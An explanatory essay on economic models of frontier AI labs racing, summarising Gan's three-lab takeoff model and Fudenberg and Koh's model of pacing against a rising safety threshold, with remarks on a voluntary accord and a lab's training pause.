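Companies can race because they believe short leads matter, even if they are wrong. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three identical labs during a takeoff period, which starts with AI that automates machine learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses a fixed share of its compute to spend on capability research. A lab that finishes earlier has better odds of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any lab destroys what all three have at stake.

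When the labs race, the takeoff takes 18 months and has a 75% chance of catastrophe. If they followed a common rule that maximised their joint payoff, it would take 69 months and the chance would be 4.1%. The extra time helps because safety research continues while capabilities advance more slowly.

Gan explains the racing by comparing what a lab gains and loses from a month's delay. At racing speed, a month's delay by all three labs would lower the cumulative hazard by 0.083, which Gan expresses as 8.3%. The labs discount the future at 0.25% a month, so each loses that much by waiting. One lab's delay removes only a third of the danger, so a lab that didn't care about finishing first would wait whenever the industry-wide figure was above three times 0.25%, or 0.75%. At 8.3%, such a lab would slow down a great deal. Competition for the prize has to account for the other 7.5 percentage points.

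The contest doesn't have to be fierce to have this effect. The labs in Gan's model race at full speed for an advantage much smaller than the ones in the case for compounding. By a calculation from Gan's fitted values, finishing a month before its two rivals would raise a lab's chance of winning the prize only from 33% to 35%, and finishing a year before them would raise it to 55%.

The labs in Gan's model know what finishing early is worth, but they would make the same choice if they were mistaken. If three labs overestimated the value of a month's lead, they would all race and finish on the same day. None of them would have been a month ahead, so they would never discover their error, but the danger they created by racing would still be real.

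In this model, a lab that did no capability research for the first four weeks could still finish on time by using about 53% of its compute for research afterwards, instead of 50%, because it would have more chips by then. A four-week pause just before the end would delay it by almost four weeks.

If one lab slows to the coordinated pace, its rivals slow only part of the way, so a voluntary pledge achieves much less than a rule for everyone. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September 2026, provides for safety audits but doesn't limit speed, and Gan finds that it would not slow the race. In Gan's model, though, all three labs would slow to the coordinated pace if they published their findings immediately, because none could get ahead. In Burtsev's simulations, by contrast, open developers reached advanced AI sooner than closed ones, because he fixed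 their research effort and they could not respond by slowing down.

The 18 months are an assumption taken, like the 75%, from the AI Futures Project's worked example. Gan chose the strength of the contest so that racing labs would spend half their compute on research. The model therefore describes a contest that could explain such a race, but it isn't evidence that labs are in one. If the chance of catastrophe is below about 12%, or the takeoff at full speed is shorter than about 13 months, no strength of contest makes the labs spend half their compute on research. This means the model doesn't fit the fastest takeoffs, where compounding would matter most.

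The 69 months also imply an extreme policy. By Gan's formula, the labs would have to cut capability research from 50% of their compute to about 0.06%, and most of the remaining progress would come from growth in the number of chips. The common rule includes only the labs' stakes, so it leaves out what customers lose by waiting and the harm a catastrophe would do to everyone else.

### Racing because the other side might

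Drew Fudenberg of MIT and Andrew Koh of Columbia leave compounding out of their model in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026). Two firms can each advance at any speed from zero to a fixed maximum, however capable they already are. If one pauses for four weeks while the other races, it stays four weeks behind until the other slows down. A safety threshold rises at a steady rate, but more slowly than the firms can advance. Whenever the leading firm is above the threshold, there is a risk of a disaster that ends both firms' profits.

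Suppose profits grow by 20% a year if both firms race, and safety advances at half their top speed. If both firms keep pace with safety instead, profits grow by 10% a year. Two firms that are level with the threshold then do better by holding back together only if racing brings an effective risk of disaster above 10% a year.

Even then, each firm might gain by pulling ahead while the other waits. Fudenberg and Koh find that if firms respond only to their current positions, racing is the only equilibrium when the risk is low, and pacing is the only one when it is high. In between, both are possible, and each firm's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. Two firms could then race simply because each expected the other to, although both would be better off holding back and neither would gain a lasting lead.

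In the pacing equilibrium, a firm that is behind races to catch up. The leader advances to a chosen distance above the safety threshold, then waits until the threshold or its rival catches up. A short delay is therefore harmless as long as both firms follow this strategy.

Several assumptions may make restraint look easier or harder than it is. The speed of safety progress is fixed, so a pause gives safety research more time but no more people or chips. The firms care only about their own profits, and pacing would be easier to sustain if they also cared about harm to others. If a leader's research sped up as it advanced, breaking the agreement would presumably be more profitable than it is here, and firms would keep to pacing only if the risk were higher.

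The two firms can also see each other's capabilities in the basic version. When Fudenberg and Koh let firms hide new capabilities for a fixed time before releasing them, pacing becomes harder to sustain, because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival responds. OpenAI restarted training on 1 October and gave that date in a statement on 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). A rival that had held back in response to the pause and had no other information could have lost three weeks before learning that OpenAI was training again.
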